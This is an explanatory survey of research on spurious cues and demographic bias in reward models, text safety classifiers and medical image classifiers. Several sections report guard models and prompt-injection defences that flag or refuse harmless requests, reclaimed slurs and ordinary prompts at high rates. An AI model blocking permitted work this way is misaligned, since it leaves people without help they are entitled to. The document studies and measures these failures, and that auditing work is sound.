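On the Reddit data, every model in this comparison favoured women over men, and most favoured black over Hispanic and Hispanic over white. On HH, the models preferred answers with no demographic statement, and "I am white." tended to score higher than "I am black." The underlying language models differed before training but converged after training on the same data, which is good evidence that the bias came from the data. Kumar and colleagues did not establish what in the data caused it, or whether the people who voted would react to such statements in the same way.

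Adding three copies of each training pair, with random statements attached and the labels unchanged, reduced the bias. The effect on accuracy became much smaller, and the preference between groups almost disappeared. Training with statements about race also reduced the bias for gender, though less than training with statements about gender did. Overall accuracy stayed about the same.

The direction of the bias can differ again when the identity appears in the prompt. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* reports that a recent Skywork reward model scored the same answer higher when the prompt described a white or male person. The increase was larger for answers that a language model had written for white or male prompts. This can lead reinforcement learning to widen the differences between groups, because only score differences between answers to the same prompt matter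 and a uniform increase would leave those unchanged.

According to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), leading open reward models avoid racial and religious stereotypes but favor gender and occupational ones. An auditor therefore can't measure demographic bias with a single number, because an average over all four categories hides these differences. Some models avoid stereotypes so strongly that they score an irrelevant answer above a coherent stereotypical one. A model's benchmark rank did not predict its gender or occupational bias.

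Similar differences occur in reward models that score images. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) compared scores for matched pictures of people of different races and genders, and found the strongest effects for prompts about occupations. The pictures differed mainly in race and gender but were not strict counterfactuals, so other visual differences may have contributed to the effects.

### African American Language

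Dialect can also suggest who wrote a text. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) compared African American Language, a variety of English spoken by many Black people in the United States and Canada, with what they call White Mainstream English. They tested 17 reward models on 1,843 non-programming items from RewardBench. A program translated the prompts and answers into African American Language using ten grammar rules and ten rules for pronunciation-based spelling.

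All 17 models agreed less often with the benchmark's labels after translation, by 4 percentage points on average and 7 at most. The drop was statistically significant for 12 models. In one example, the reward model correctly gave a refusal the higher score when the prompt was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" When the prompt became "What my partner iPhone PIN?", it gave the higher score to an answer that stated the PIN as 1234.

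The reward models scored answers translated into African American Language 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations lower than the originals. Every model scored replies in White Mainstream English higher, even when the prompt was in African American Language.

But the translation probably changed more than the dialect. Speakers had judged each grammar rule at least 91.4% accurate. If every rule were only 91.4% accurate and errors were independent, a text with five changes would be free of errors only 64% of the time. In an earlier evaluation of the spelling rules, readers rated the translations 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness. One translated answer asks the user to "uploat" test results. The rule may reflect pronunciation, but a reward model could treat the word as a typo.

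Mire and colleagues also used 2,365 pairs in which the original text, mostly from Twitter, was in African American Language and people had written the White Mainstream English version. Six models favoured White Mainstream English, nine favoured African American Language, and two showed no clear preference. All but one of the differences were at most half a standard deviation.

The direction of translation may explain part of the contrast. In the first set, the translated texts were in African American Language, and all 17 models favoured the originals. In the second set, the translated texts were in White Mainstream English, and more models favoured the originals than the translations. Reward models would produce this pattern if they penalised traces of translation as well as dialect. The second set also consisted largely of social media posts without prompts, unlike the texts that reward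 models normally score. An auditor could separate the effect of dialect from that of damaged text by adding a control with an equal number of spelling and grammar changes that belong to no dialect. Until someone runs this control, the evidence for a bias against African American Language is suggestive, and the large effects on the program's translations overstate that bias.

Which dialect a reward model should favour in replies is also uncertain. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American Language rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English. That wouldn't justify the lower accuracy, since a request for someone's PIN should get the same refusal in any dialect.

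### Where the shortcuts come from

The clearest evidence that small flaws in the data can create a bias comes from an experiment by Zhang and colleagues. They removed every pair containing bold text or lists from a preference dataset, then added a few pairs in which the answers differed only in that the preferred one used bold text or a list. When these pairs made up 0.7% of the data, the reward model's preference for lists rose from 51% to 77.5%. Its preference for bold text, which filtering alone had not eliminated, rose from 57.5% to 88%.

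The bias passed to the language models trained on the reward models' scores. The original language model already used lists and bold text often, and training with any of the reward models, including the one trained on filtered data, made it use them more.

In ordinary datasets nobody plants the flaw, so researchers have to infer which features the model learned. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained the same small reward model 25 times on different parts of a dataset. Each pair was in the training data 20 times and absent five times. For every pair they calculated

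memorisation = P(correct choice when the pair was in training) − P(correct choice when it was not)

This counterfactual measure of memorisation varies the training data and keeps the input unchanged. A high value means that the model got the pair right only after training on it, usually because the pair broke a rule that worked elsewhere. The researchers labelled each answer with 84 features, such as length, politeness and refusal, and looked for the features that predicted memorisation.

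In one dataset, PRISM, 21 language models had written the answers, and which model wrote an answer was one of the strongest predictors. The reward models learned to favour the style of language models that people usually preferred, and had to memorise the cases where those models lost. In the other dataset, memorisation was high for people with at most a secondary education. Nearly all of them were recruited in a second round, and they did not differ from other participants in English proficiency or choice of topics. The reward models had apparently learned a cue that came from how the researchers collected the data.

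Length and compliance followed the same pattern. On new pairs, the reward models favoured longer answers and answers that did what the user asked. When people preferred a brief answer or a refusal, the models chose correctly mainly on pairs they had already seen. They also memorised pairs in which people had strongly preferred one answer, although that capacity would have been better used on subtle or controversial comparisons.

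Verhoeven and colleagues stress that these are associations. Each pair was absent from only five training runs, so the estimates are noisy. The features explained 39% of the variation in memorisation in one dataset and 33% in the other. A reward model may favour a language model's answers for their accuracy as well as their style. To separate the two, an auditor could rewrite one model's answers in another's style without changing the facts, then check whether the score changes with the style.

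## Which spurious cues have been found in text safety classifiers?

Spurious cues can lead a safety classifier to block harmless posts or questions. Researchers first documented such errors in toxicity classifiers, which estimate how likely readers are to find a comment rude or disrespectful. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2018) examined classifiers trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The classifiers gave high toxicity scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man" because "gay" appeared unusually often in the comments that people had labelled toxic.

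A year later, Sap and colleagues described a similar bias against African American Language (their term is African American English) in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*. Markers of the dialect correlated with hate speech labels in the training data, and classifiers trained on this data rated text by Black authors as more toxic than text by white authors. Classifiers could flag even an inoffensive greeting as toxic if it contained these markers.

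### Swapping the identity word

Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, proposed a test called counterfactual token fairness. The auditor lists identity words, replaces one with another in a comment and compares the scores. A classifier passes if

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε for every comment x and every swapped copy x′

where f is the toxicity score, from 0 to 1, and ε is the largest difference the auditor will tolerate. To measure how far a classifier falls short, the auditor averages |f(x) − f(x′)| over all the swapped copies of a comment, then over all the comments. This average is the gap.

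The table shows scores that Garg and colleagues report for five sentences, with the gap for each one calculated from the other four.

| Sentence | Toxicity score | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Some people are gay | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| Some people are Muslim | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Some people are Jewish | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Some people are Christian | 0.04 | 0.41 |
| Some people are straight | 0.02 | 0.42 |

For the first sentence, the calculation is (0.52 + 0.70 + 0.94 + 0.96) / 4 = 0.78. A website that removes comments scoring above 0.5 would remove only this sentence. Changing "Christian" to "Muslim" raises the score by 0.42 without flipping the verdict, so the change affects the gap but not the flip rate.

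However, the gap doesn't show which word scored higher, so an auditor should record that too. For example, "Some people are straight" has a large gap although its score is correct. The gap also includes any erratic score changes caused by rewording, which control edits can measure.

This classifier had an average gap of 0.14 when Garg and colleagues swapped 35 identity words for one another in real harmless comments of at most ten tokens. They left out longer comments because swaps in them are more likely to produce nonsense.

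### When the swap should change the verdict

"That's so gay" is a common insult on internet forums and "That's so straight" is not, so a classifier should score the first higher for toxicity. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals. An audit that requires equal scores for them would wrongly report a fault.

Training a classifier to give nearly the same score to every swapped copy of a comment can also leave the attacked group with less protection. When Garg and colleagues did this, their classifier missed 83 toxic comments that the original had caught. One of the researchers judged that 27 of them had asymmetric counterfactuals. The new classifier also caught 20 toxic comments that the original had missed, none of which had asymmetric counterfactuals.

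The paper concentrates on harmless comments because they usually stay harmless whichever group they mention. If a comment is toxic only because it attacks one group, replacing that group with another will usually make it harmless, so its score should change. The original classifier's gap was 0.24 on toxic comments and 0.14 on harmless ones, and some of the larger gap may be justified for this reason.

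The rule has exceptions, so someone still has to read the swapped copies. For example, a harmless comment about "black power" may become toxic when the phrase is changed to "white power".

### What generated rewrites add

Swapping one identity word can make a sentence inconsistent. Garg and colleagues give the example of "Christians go to church", which needs two changes to become "Jews go to temple". *Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification* (2022) addresses this by changing several identity words at once, but a word list can still miss indirect references.

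In *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing*, Fryer and colleagues used a language model to rewrite comments, giving it instructions such as "make this not about Muslims". In one comment, it changed headscarves to yarmulkes and a Muslim woman to a Jewish man. In another, it replaced a Jewish gun owners' organisation, including its acronym, with the National Rifle Association.

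They compared this method with simpler ones on 200 harmless comments that mentioned Islam. People judged a copy usable if it was fluent, no longer referred to Islam, deserved the same label and stayed reasonably close in meaning. The researchers then ran the usable copies through Perspective, a toxicity classifier from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw.

| Method | Usable copies | Average change in toxicity score |
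|---|---|---|
| Delete the identity words | 33% | −0.17 |
| Swap them for Christian equivalents | 84.5% | −0.08 |
| Rewrite with the language model | 62% | −0.15 |

The swap between Islam and Christianity produced the most usable copies but the smallest change in score. Fryer and colleagues suspect that Perspective associated all religions with toxicity, which this swap can't reveal. The large drop in score after the deletions supports this explanation. The deletions worked on only a third of the comments, but every usable copy received the highest rating for similarity of meaning, so unrelated changes probably didn't cause the drop.

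The rewrites are weaker evidence because many of them weren't minimal. Only 14% were both usable and given the highest similarity rating. In one, the Muslim Brotherhood, Saudi Arabia and Qatar became Democrats, Republicans and the Supreme Court, which changes the topic as well as the religion. The averages also come from different subsets of comments, because each method failed on different comments.

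Rewrites didn't outperform word swaps for every group. For comments about sexual orientation, the score fell by 0.25 with rewrites and 0.28 with swaps, although only ten swapped copies were usable. Swaps can also leave an indirect reference to the minority group, because people seldom mention a majority identity without a reason. For example, a comment about "cisgender athletes" still refers indirectly to transgender people.

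### Identity words in commercial moderation services

Companies that run websites can send each post to a paid moderation service, which returns a score. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues audited five such services in 2024 (*Lost in Moderation*, 2025). They first measured false-positive rates, the share of harmless texts that a service flags, on four existing datasets. These consist largely of machine-written text with implicit hate (ToxiGen), longer online comments (Civil Comments), short posts with explicit hate (HateXplain) and posts about stereotypes (SBIC).

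| Service | ToxiGen | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.2% | 7.5% | 44.2% | 12.9% |
| Google | 39.1% | 58.4% | 76.8% | 50.3% |
| Microsoft | 16.4% | 20.4% | 61.2% | 32.0% |
| OpenAI | 5.6% | 17.1% | 41.1% | 9.0% |
| Perspective | 1.2% | 3.3% | 42.3% | 21.8% |

These rates come from ordinary test sets and depend on the threshold for flagging a text. They can also differ greatly between groups. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen texts about Jewish people. Half of the 400 were harmless, so it must have flagged at least 185 of those 200.

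To isolate the effect of identity words, Hartmann and colleagues built minimal pairs of sentences. They took 34 pairs of neutral words, each matching a marginalised group with a dominant one, and swapped them in about 26,000 template sentences and 9,000 sentences from HateXplain. Sentences with "gay" scored 0.24 higher on average than the same sentences with its counterpart. The effect for LGBTQIA+ words as a whole was smaller but appeared in every service and both sets of sentences. Words for Latino people often led to lower scores than words for white people.

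The effects were mostly larger in harmless sentences than in hateful ones, partly because an identity word can add little to a sentence that already scores close to the maximum of 1. A classifier could learn this shortcut from HateXplain, where 85% of the sentences containing the neutral identity words had a hate speech label.

The researchers then read 928 of the false positives, using a method that masks words to estimate how much each contributed to the score. They attributed 15–27% of the errors by four of the services, and 6% of Perspective's, to an identity word in an otherwise neutral sentence. Replies that opposed hate speech accounted for another 6–9%. The researchers considered 2–13% of the texts hateful, so some of the supposed false positives may have been classified correctly.

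### Reclaimed slurs, dialect and language

People sometimes reclaim a slur for their own group, using it to express pride or friendship. Because the same slur can be hateful in one post and harmless in another, reclaimed slurs are a good test of whether a classifier relies on the word alone. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight models on 300 social media posts from an existing dataset, each containing a racist, homophobic or sexist slur. At least five members of the relevant community had labelled each post, and about 59% of the posts counted as reclaimed use.

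The guard model WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use of a slur, a false-positive rate of 100%, and nearly all derogatory uses. WildGuard was designed for chatbot requests, so social media posts are unfamiliar input. But Llama Guard 3 also flagged many reclaimed uses, mostly as hate, although its written policy defines hate as content that demeans or dehumanises people. Across the audited guard models and general-purpose language models, agreement with the community's majority ranged from slightly worse than chance to weak, and was lowest for the racist slur.

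These were different posts, so the audit doesn't show how much each verdict depended on the slur. An auditor could find out by replacing the slur in each reclaimed post with a neutral word such as "friend".

ShieldGemma reads a written policy along with each post. In their one controlled change, Chance and Chang added a statement to the policy that reclaimed language doesn't violate it. ShieldGemma's estimated probability of a violation fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed posts and 0.06 for derogatory ones. They conclude that ShieldGemma became more lenient without getting better at telling the two uses apart. The larger drop for reclaimed posts suggests a slight improvement, but the added statement also makes ShieldGemma more likely to miss real abuse.

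The evidence on dialect in current classifiers is limited. Hartmann and colleagues attributed 1–7% of the false positives they read to dialect, but that share would be small in any dataset with few posts in dialect. It doesn't show how often classifiers flag harmless posts by speakers of African American Language.

Swapping identity words can't show whether a safety classifier penalises a dialect. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) describes earlier research in which language models described African Americans positively when the prompt named their race, but judged them negatively when only dialect implied it. A guard model could similarly pass a test with the word "Black" and still penalise the dialect. The direct test would be to score the same harmless posts in two dialects, as researchers have done with reward models.

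*Watching the AI Watchdogs* (Achara and Chhabra, 2025) cites a finding by Nogara and colleagues that Perspective moderated German content more than content in other languages. Comparing harmless posts with their translations would be fairer, but a translation changes every word and may change the tone, so it isn't a minimal edit.

### Harmless requests that look dangerous

Guard models also react to words associated with crime or violence. Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, found that current models often rely on keywords that merely correlate with the labels in their training data. The models' accuracy falls sharply when the distribution of keywords changes.

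Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Refusal Looks Safe* that guard models can also treat refusal language as evidence of harmlessness when refusals in their training data were almost always labelled harmless.

*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) showed guard models prompts from XSTest, a benchmark for exaggerated caution, revealing each prompt from left to right, a tenth at a time. Several models' "unsafe" scores jumped when a short, alarming fragment appeared. Each version adds only a few words to the last, so this is close to a minimal edit. A jump isn't necessarily an error, because the opening of a harmless question can be alarming until the rest makes its purpose clear, but the score should then fall again.

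The most direct test of single words was on a related defence, in which developers train language models to ignore instructions that an attacker has hidden in a document or web page. According to *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026), inserting one word or symbol that is common in attack data raised these models' refusals of harmless requests by up to 50%. Placing harmless tasks late in the prompt also raised their rejection rate from below 10% to as much as 90%, although a task's position has nothing to do with whether it is safe.

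For harmless text that only looks harmful, Kuamr, Birur and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, compared many filters on two sets of prompts. PHTest contains harmless prompts written to provoke false alarms. The other set comes from the company Guardrails AI, and the researchers removed its harmful prompts by filtering and manual checks. They report F1 scores, which combine two kinds of error, but if every prompt is harmless the score depends only on false alarms:

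false-positive rate = 2(1 − F1) / (2 − F1)

The table applies this formula to some of their results, so the rates are estimates.

| Filter | PHTest | Guardrails AI prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 6% | 25% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 19% | 24% |
| Amazon Bedrock | 12% | 62% |
| GPT-4o | 5% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, told to reason first | 8% | 25% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, told to reason first | 30% | 31% |

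Bedrock's filter did even worse on a public collection of ordinary ChatGPT prompts, where its F1 score of 0.112 implies that it flagged about 94% of them. Many of these prompts ask the chatbot to play a role, which the filter may have mistaken for an attack.

Kuamr and colleagues write that detailed instructions and step-by-step reasoning helped language models to handle difficult cases. Their results on these harmless prompts point the other way. Reasoning raised the false-positive rate of all four language models they tested, and it did so most for Gemini and Mistral Large. The prompts stayed the same and only the filter's instructions changed, which makes this comparison more reliable than one between different products. (The researchers work for Enkrypt AI, which sells one of the products in the comparison.)

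A filter that never flags anything would get a perfect score on harmless prompts, so a perfect score isn't necessarily a good sign. Microsoft's Azure filter had no false alarms on PHTest, but it missed most of the harmful prompts in several other tests. *TRACE* therefore reports both kinds of error for 18 guard models. PolyGuard-8B, one of the better balanced, flagged 9.1% of safe prompts and missed 9.6% of unsafe ones.

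False alarms also depend on which text the guard model checks. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), Llama Guard flagged 2.7% of harmless tasks for a simulated robot when it checked text at the perception stage, and 18.4% when it checked text at the planning stage. An auditor should therefore test the guard model on the same kind of text it will check in use.

### Where minimal pairs and test sets disagree

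Most of the recent evidence comes from ordinary test sets, such as false-positive rates for reclaimed slurs, alarming requests and robot tasks. These rates measure how often a classifier is wrong, but they don't identify which feature causes the errors. Among the audits from 2025 and 2026, the clearest minimal edits to harmless text are Hartmann and colleagues' word swaps and the single-word insertions in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*.

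The two kinds of evidence can rank the same services differently. Achara and Chhabra compared how often four moderation services flagged real comments about different groups. OpenAI's service had the largest differences, especially between sexual orientations, and Google's had almost none. In Hartmann and colleagues' word swaps, OpenAI's service was the least biased of the five tested.

Real comments about different groups differ in topic, tone and the number of actual insults, all of which the word swaps hold fixed. The studies may also have used different versions and thresholds of OpenAI's service. Google's service may also have appeared fair because it flagged far more text than the other services, and a service that flags nearly everything will flag text about every group at similar rates.

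An ordinary test set can point to the wrong cue. Hartmann and colleagues found that swapping identity words for Muslims had no large effect on Google's classifier, although its high false-positive rates for that group had led them to expect a strong reaction. They suggest that related words such as "Islam", which they hadn't swapped, may have caused the errors. A low false-positive rate can also hide a spurious cue. Perspective flagged only 1.2% of the harmless texts in ToxiGen, but in the swap tests it gave higher scores to sentences with LGBTQIA+ words.

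## Which spurious cues have been found in image classifiers?

The best-known spurious cues in image classifiers are a copyright tag that helped classifiers recognise horses, hospital markers that helped them recognise pneumonia, and the snow behind wolves in photos. Delzer and Bender describe all three, along with networks that identified cancer in tissue samples by the staining patterns of particular laboratories or scanners.

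Researchers exposed the first three cues without generated counterfactuals. Lapuschkin and colleagues found the copyright tag in 2019 with heatmaps, which colour each part of an image by how much it contributed to the output. They clustered the heatmaps of many photos to reveal the classifier's different strategies. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues also highlighted important regions to show that their classifier used the snow, a cue they had planted by choosing training photos in which only the wolves stood in snow. The main evidence for the pneumonia cue came in 2018, when Zech and colleagues found that models often did worse on X-rays from hospitals that had supplied none of the training data.

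A copyright tag is easy to spot on a heatmap because it is small and well away from the horse. Other cues, such as colour casts, cover the whole image, including the object that the classifier is supposed to recognise. Delzer and Bender list colour casts and background textures among the simple features that networks tend to use rather than more complex, relevant ones.

### What an edited image adds to a heatmap

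A heatmap shows which regions of an image affected the classifier's prediction, but not which features of those regions did. If it highlights the lungs, the classifier may have responded to cloudy patches or to their absence. An edited image shows the change that would flip the prediction.

In *GANterfactual*, Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022) tested whether counterfactual images help people understand a pneumonia classifier. They trained one GAN to make healthy lungs look diseased and another to do the reverse, and penalised edits that left the classifier's prediction unchanged. These edits flipped 95% of predictions. Without the penalty, only 38% flipped, because the GANs learned differences between healthy and diseased X-rays whether or not the classifier used them.

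The 118 participants, nearly all without experience in healthcare, saw either the edits or one of two kinds of heatmap. They then had to predict the classifier's verdict on 12 X-rays. The classifier had got half of these wrong, so diagnosing an X-ray correctly did not guarantee predicting the verdict correctly. Participants who saw the edits scored about 1.5 standard deviations higher than those who saw either kind of heatmap. They were also more likely to recognise that the classifier relied on cloudiness in the lungs. Participants who saw heatmaps often named locations instead, such as the abdomen or the spine.

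Cloudiness is a legitimate sign of pneumonia, so this experiment doesn't show that people would notice a shortcut. Mertes and colleagues also expect edits to help most when texture matters more than location. For a copyright tag, a heatmap would probably work as well, and it requires no generator. But heatmaps can give false reassurance. Participants who saw one of the two kinds of heatmap trusted the classifier about as much as those who saw the edits, but understood it less well.

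### Pink skin, hair and lighting in skin cancer classifiers

It is difficult to explain a classifier's decision about a skin lesion with a heatmap, because colour, texture and pigment patterns overlap in the same pixels. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues used edited images to audit five classifiers that distinguish melanoma from harmless lesions that resemble it. Two came from the smartphone apps Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection. The others were DeepDerm, which reproduces a well-known academic classifier; ModelDerm, an early version of a classifier later approved for use in Europe; and one modelled on the winner of a 2020 competition.

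The audit covered ordinary clinical photos and dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a magnifying instrument. DeGrave and colleagues trained a separate GAN for each classifier and type of image. Each GAN learned to change an image into a realistic one that received a chosen classifier output, and to recover the original from the changed version. In an earlier version of this technique, the discriminator compared generated images with real ones that had the same classifier output. This encouraged the generator to copy anything typical of those images, including features the classifier ignored. The researchers removed that incentive by comparing generated images with real ones regardless of their classifier output.

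The GAN made two versions of each photo, one that the classifier labelled benign and one that it labelled malignant. The researchers compared these two versions, so any general trace of the generator was present in both. They used 192 photos for which the edits worked on all five classifiers and showed no visible artefacts, which gave them 960 pairs.

Two dermatologists, each with six years of experience, examined the pairs independently. They didn't know which classifier a pair came from or which version it had labelled malignant. They chose the version that looked more like melanoma and then described the differences, at first in their own words. The researchers turned these descriptions into a list of standard terms, but the dermatologists could still add new ones. This avoids the limits of a fixed list but is slow. Twenty pairs took about half an hour, so 960 would take each dermatologist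 about 24 hours.

The most frequent difference for every classifier was darker pigment in the lesion, which dermatologists also treat as a warning sign. Darker pigment made every classifier more likely to predict malignancy, except ModelDerm on dermoscopic images, which it had never been trained on. The classifiers also used other recognised signs, such as the number of colours in a lesion. The cues below are more doubtful.

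| Cue | Effect on the verdict |
|---|---|
| Pinker skin | Towards benign for DeepDerm, towards malignant for Scanoma |
| Hair | Usually towards benign on dermoscopic images, sometimes towards malignant on clinical photos |
| Brown spots around the lesion | Direction depends on the classifier |
| Prominent skin grooves | Towards benign for Scanoma and ModelDerm |
| Darker skin around the lesion | Towards malignant on clinical photos |
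| Darker image or cooler colours | Influenced the competition classifier |

Some of these cues may carry medical information. Brown spots can indicate sun exposure, a risk factor for melanoma, and hair can indicate where on the body a lesion is. Pinkness is harder to justify because it could come from a photo's lighting or colour balance, as DeGrave explains in *More than skin deep* (2024), an account of the audit from the University of Washington's Allen School.

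The researchers tested this cue separately, since a program can change an image's colour without altering the lesion's shape or texture. When they shifted the colours of all 20,260 dermoscopic images, the classifiers' outputs changed in the same direction as they had with the GAN's edits. The largest effect was a drop of 0.17 in DeepDerm's score, on a scale from 0 to 1. This is the strongest evidence in the audit, because it doesn't depend on the GAN or on the dermatologists' descriptions. The evidence for hair and skin grooves is weaker, because no comparable technique could reliably add or remove most of the other features.

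How often a cue appeared in the pairs is also a poor measure of how strongly it affects the classifier's score. The dermatologists noticed pinker skin in up to 42% of one classifier's dermoscopic pairs, but that figure depends on how easily the GAN can produce the change and how easily a person can see it. A subtle change that strongly affects the score could go unnoticed.

The darker skin in the edited clinical photos raises a more serious problem, because a classifier that treats dark skin as a sign of cancer will raise more false alarms for patients with dark skin. All five classifiers were sensitive to this change, especially the competition classifier, which had trained only on light skin. But the edits don't show whether the classifiers responded to skin tone, lighting or camera exposure, because the GAN may have changed them together. DeGrave and colleagues consider sensitivity to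 any of the three worrying, since cameras often reproduce light skin more accurately than dark skin. An auditor could isolate the effect of lighting by photographing the same patient under different lights.

### Eyeliner, exposure and collarbones

While the dermatology audit examined classifiers meant to do a dermatologist's job, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2024), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, also examined classifiers that predict things doctors can't normally see, such as a person's blood sugar from a photo of the eye. They applied StylEx, the GAN that changes one style coordinate at a time, to eight prediction tasks and ranked the coordinates by how often changing one moved the classifier's output by more than 0.15.

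A panel of engineers, social scientists and clinicians then interpreted the edits. An ophthalmologist described the changes to eyes and retinas, and a radiologist described the changes to chest X-rays. The table gives examples of what they found, with each classifier's AUC (0.5 is no better than guessing).

| Prediction | AUC | Change that raised the prediction | Panel's interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
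| Cataract | 0.87 | Spokes in the lens | Known sign |
| Low haemoglobin | 0.79 | Fainter vessels on the eye's surface | Known sign |
| Low haemoglobin | 0.79 | Thicker eyeliner | Probably confounded with sex |
| High blood sugar | 0.70 | Paler eyelid margin | Possible sign of gland disease |
| High blood sugar | 0.70 | Thinner pale ring around the cornea | Possibly due to which patients stayed in the dataset |
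| Smoker | 0.71 | Wider retinal veins | Known association |
| High blood pressure | 0.78 | Narrower retinal arteries | Known association |
| Male sex | 0.94 | More visible vessels behind the retina | Contradicts earlier research |
| Abnormal chest X-ray | 0.97 | Enlarged left side of the heart | Known sign |
| Abnormal chest X-ray | 0.97 | Darker image | Possibly due to portable X-ray machines |
| Black race | 0.96 | Lower collarbones | Probably confounded with how the X-ray was taken |

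Eyeliner is the clearest spurious cue. Low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age, and women are more likely to wear eye make-up. The researchers also trained the same classifier to predict sex, and thicker eyeliner raised its predicted probability that the person was female. Eyeliner may therefore improve the classifier's accuracy on this dataset, but wearing make-up shouldn't make a patient appear more anaemic.

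The darker X-rays probably reflect how hospitals work. Staff often use portable machines for patients who are too ill to stand, and the exposure of these images varies more. A classifier could therefore learn that certain exposures go with illness. The panel proposed this explanation but didn't test it. (The results section describes the darker images as over-exposed, while the summary calls them under-exposed.)

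The pale ring around the cornea shows why the panel needed to know where the data came from. Both the ring and high blood sugar become more common with age, so a thicker ring should have raised the prediction, but it lowered it. The photos came from a diabetes screening programme that refers its sickest patients elsewhere, and the panel suggested that the older patients who remained were unusually healthy. Neither a heatmap nor an edited image could have shown how the patients were selected.

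The edits also surprised the panel by linking higher collarbones to a lower prediction of Black race. The panel had expected the opposite, because portable X-rays tend to show collarbones higher in the image and Black patients have higher hospitalisation rates. In this dataset, though, white patients made up a larger share of the portable X-rays than of the standard ones. Lang and Cole-Lewis (2024), in a summary of the study under the same title, report that this difference matches the direction the edits suggested. The explanation is plausible, but other differences between the groups may have contributed.

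Lang and colleagues stress that their method doesn't establish causality. The edits are good evidence that eyeliner changes the classifier's output, provided nothing else in the photo changed, but the edits don't show why eyeliner and haemoglobin are related in the patients. The results are also less informative when the classifier is weak. Four of the eight classifiers fell short of the target AUC of about 0.8, and the features those four rely on may be of little medical interest.

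### Gender as a stand-in for blond hair

The eyeliner helped a classifier predict a patient's sex, and through it her haemoglobin level. A classifier can similarly use gender to predict hair colour. Bender and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a large collection of celebrity photos in which most of the blond people are women. Their method, SCE, flipped the classifier's prediction either by darkening the hair or by changing features associated with being male or female, in one example by adding a beard.

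A beard has no bearing on hair colour, so the second kind of edit shows that the classifier uses a person's apparent gender as a demographic proxy for hair colour. The problem would barely show in average accuracy on CelebA. The errors would mostly affect blond men, who are rare in the dataset, and dark-haired women.

SCE flipped 91% of this classifier's verdicts, and 98% of those flips also worked on a copy of the classifier. DiME flipped 92%, but only 64% of its flips worked on the copy. The finding about gender is less precise. Bender and colleagues based it on looking at the edited photos and didn't report how often the edits changed gendered features, so it shows that the classifier uses gender as a proxy but not how much it relies on it.

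SCE made faces "less smiling" to a smile classifier by covering the smile with heavy make-up or outlining the face in black. Someone has to interpret these edits, because make-up could be a real cue in celebrity photos, while a black outline is more likely to be a pattern that affects the classifier but seldom occurs in practice.

### Converting chest X-rays between racial groups

Ma and colleagues tested whether diagnostic classifiers depended on one chosen attribute, self-reported race, whereas the audits so far searched for any feature that would change the output. They trained 100 classifiers on each of two large collections of chest X-rays, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. The classifiers had ten designs and were trained to detect five conditions: an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs, solidified lung tissue, collapsed lung tissue and fluid around the lungs.

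Their generator converted X-rays between Asian, Black and white patients. It first compressed the X-ray into a code, and a second network shifted the code to remove information about race. A diffusion model then used the shifted code and the new racial label to produce an X-ray. The researchers ran the converted X-rays through each classifier and tested statistically whether its predictions depended on race.

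The test was judged against an estimate of each classifier's bias, based on the share of cases in which changing the race left the expected prediction the same. A classifier counted as biased if that share was below 80%. The test flagged 96.3% of the biased classifiers on CheXpert and 95.7% on MIMIC-CXR. It also flagged 15.3% and 14.7% of the least biased classifiers, respectively. Every classifier for fluid around the lungs counted as biased.

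These percentages show how well the test agreed with the researchers' estimate of bias, not how common racial bias is in medical AI. The estimate also depends on how the generator separates race from the rest of the X-ray, so a fault in the generator could affect both the test and the estimate used to judge it.

Two common fairness measures agreed much less with the estimate. One compares how often a classifier gives a positive result to each group, and the other compares how often it detects disease in patients who have it. Both compare different patients, so differences in health between the groups can distort them. For example, an accurate classifier fails the first measure if a disease is more common in one group.

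Ma and colleagues used other networks to assess the quality of the converted X-rays. One, trained to recognise race from X-rays, assigned 89–94% of the converted images to the intended group. They recommend that radiologists inspect such images for anatomical errors, but don't report having this done for their own. If a conversion added a faint shadow to a lung, a sound classifier could change its diagnosis for a legitimate reason, and the test would then wrongly count it as biased.

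The test also doesn't identify which visual cue in the conversion changed the classifier's predictions. The classifier may have responded to bone density, the position of the collarbones or something that no radiologist has described. StylEx is more useful for identifying cues because it shows each change separately.

### When editing race or sex changes other features

The main objection to these conversions is that a generator learns what race or sex looks like from its training images, so it also learns whatever else differs between the groups in them. If a generator trained on Lang and colleagues' eye photos converted a man's eye into a woman's, it might add eyeliner. A classifier that responded to the eyeliner would then appear to depend directly on sex.

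Lang and colleagues' race classifier used chest X-rays from the MIMIC project in Boston, in which the racial mix differed between portable and standard images. One of Ma and colleagues' two X-ray collections comes from the same project, so their generator may have moved the collarbones when it changed a patient's race.

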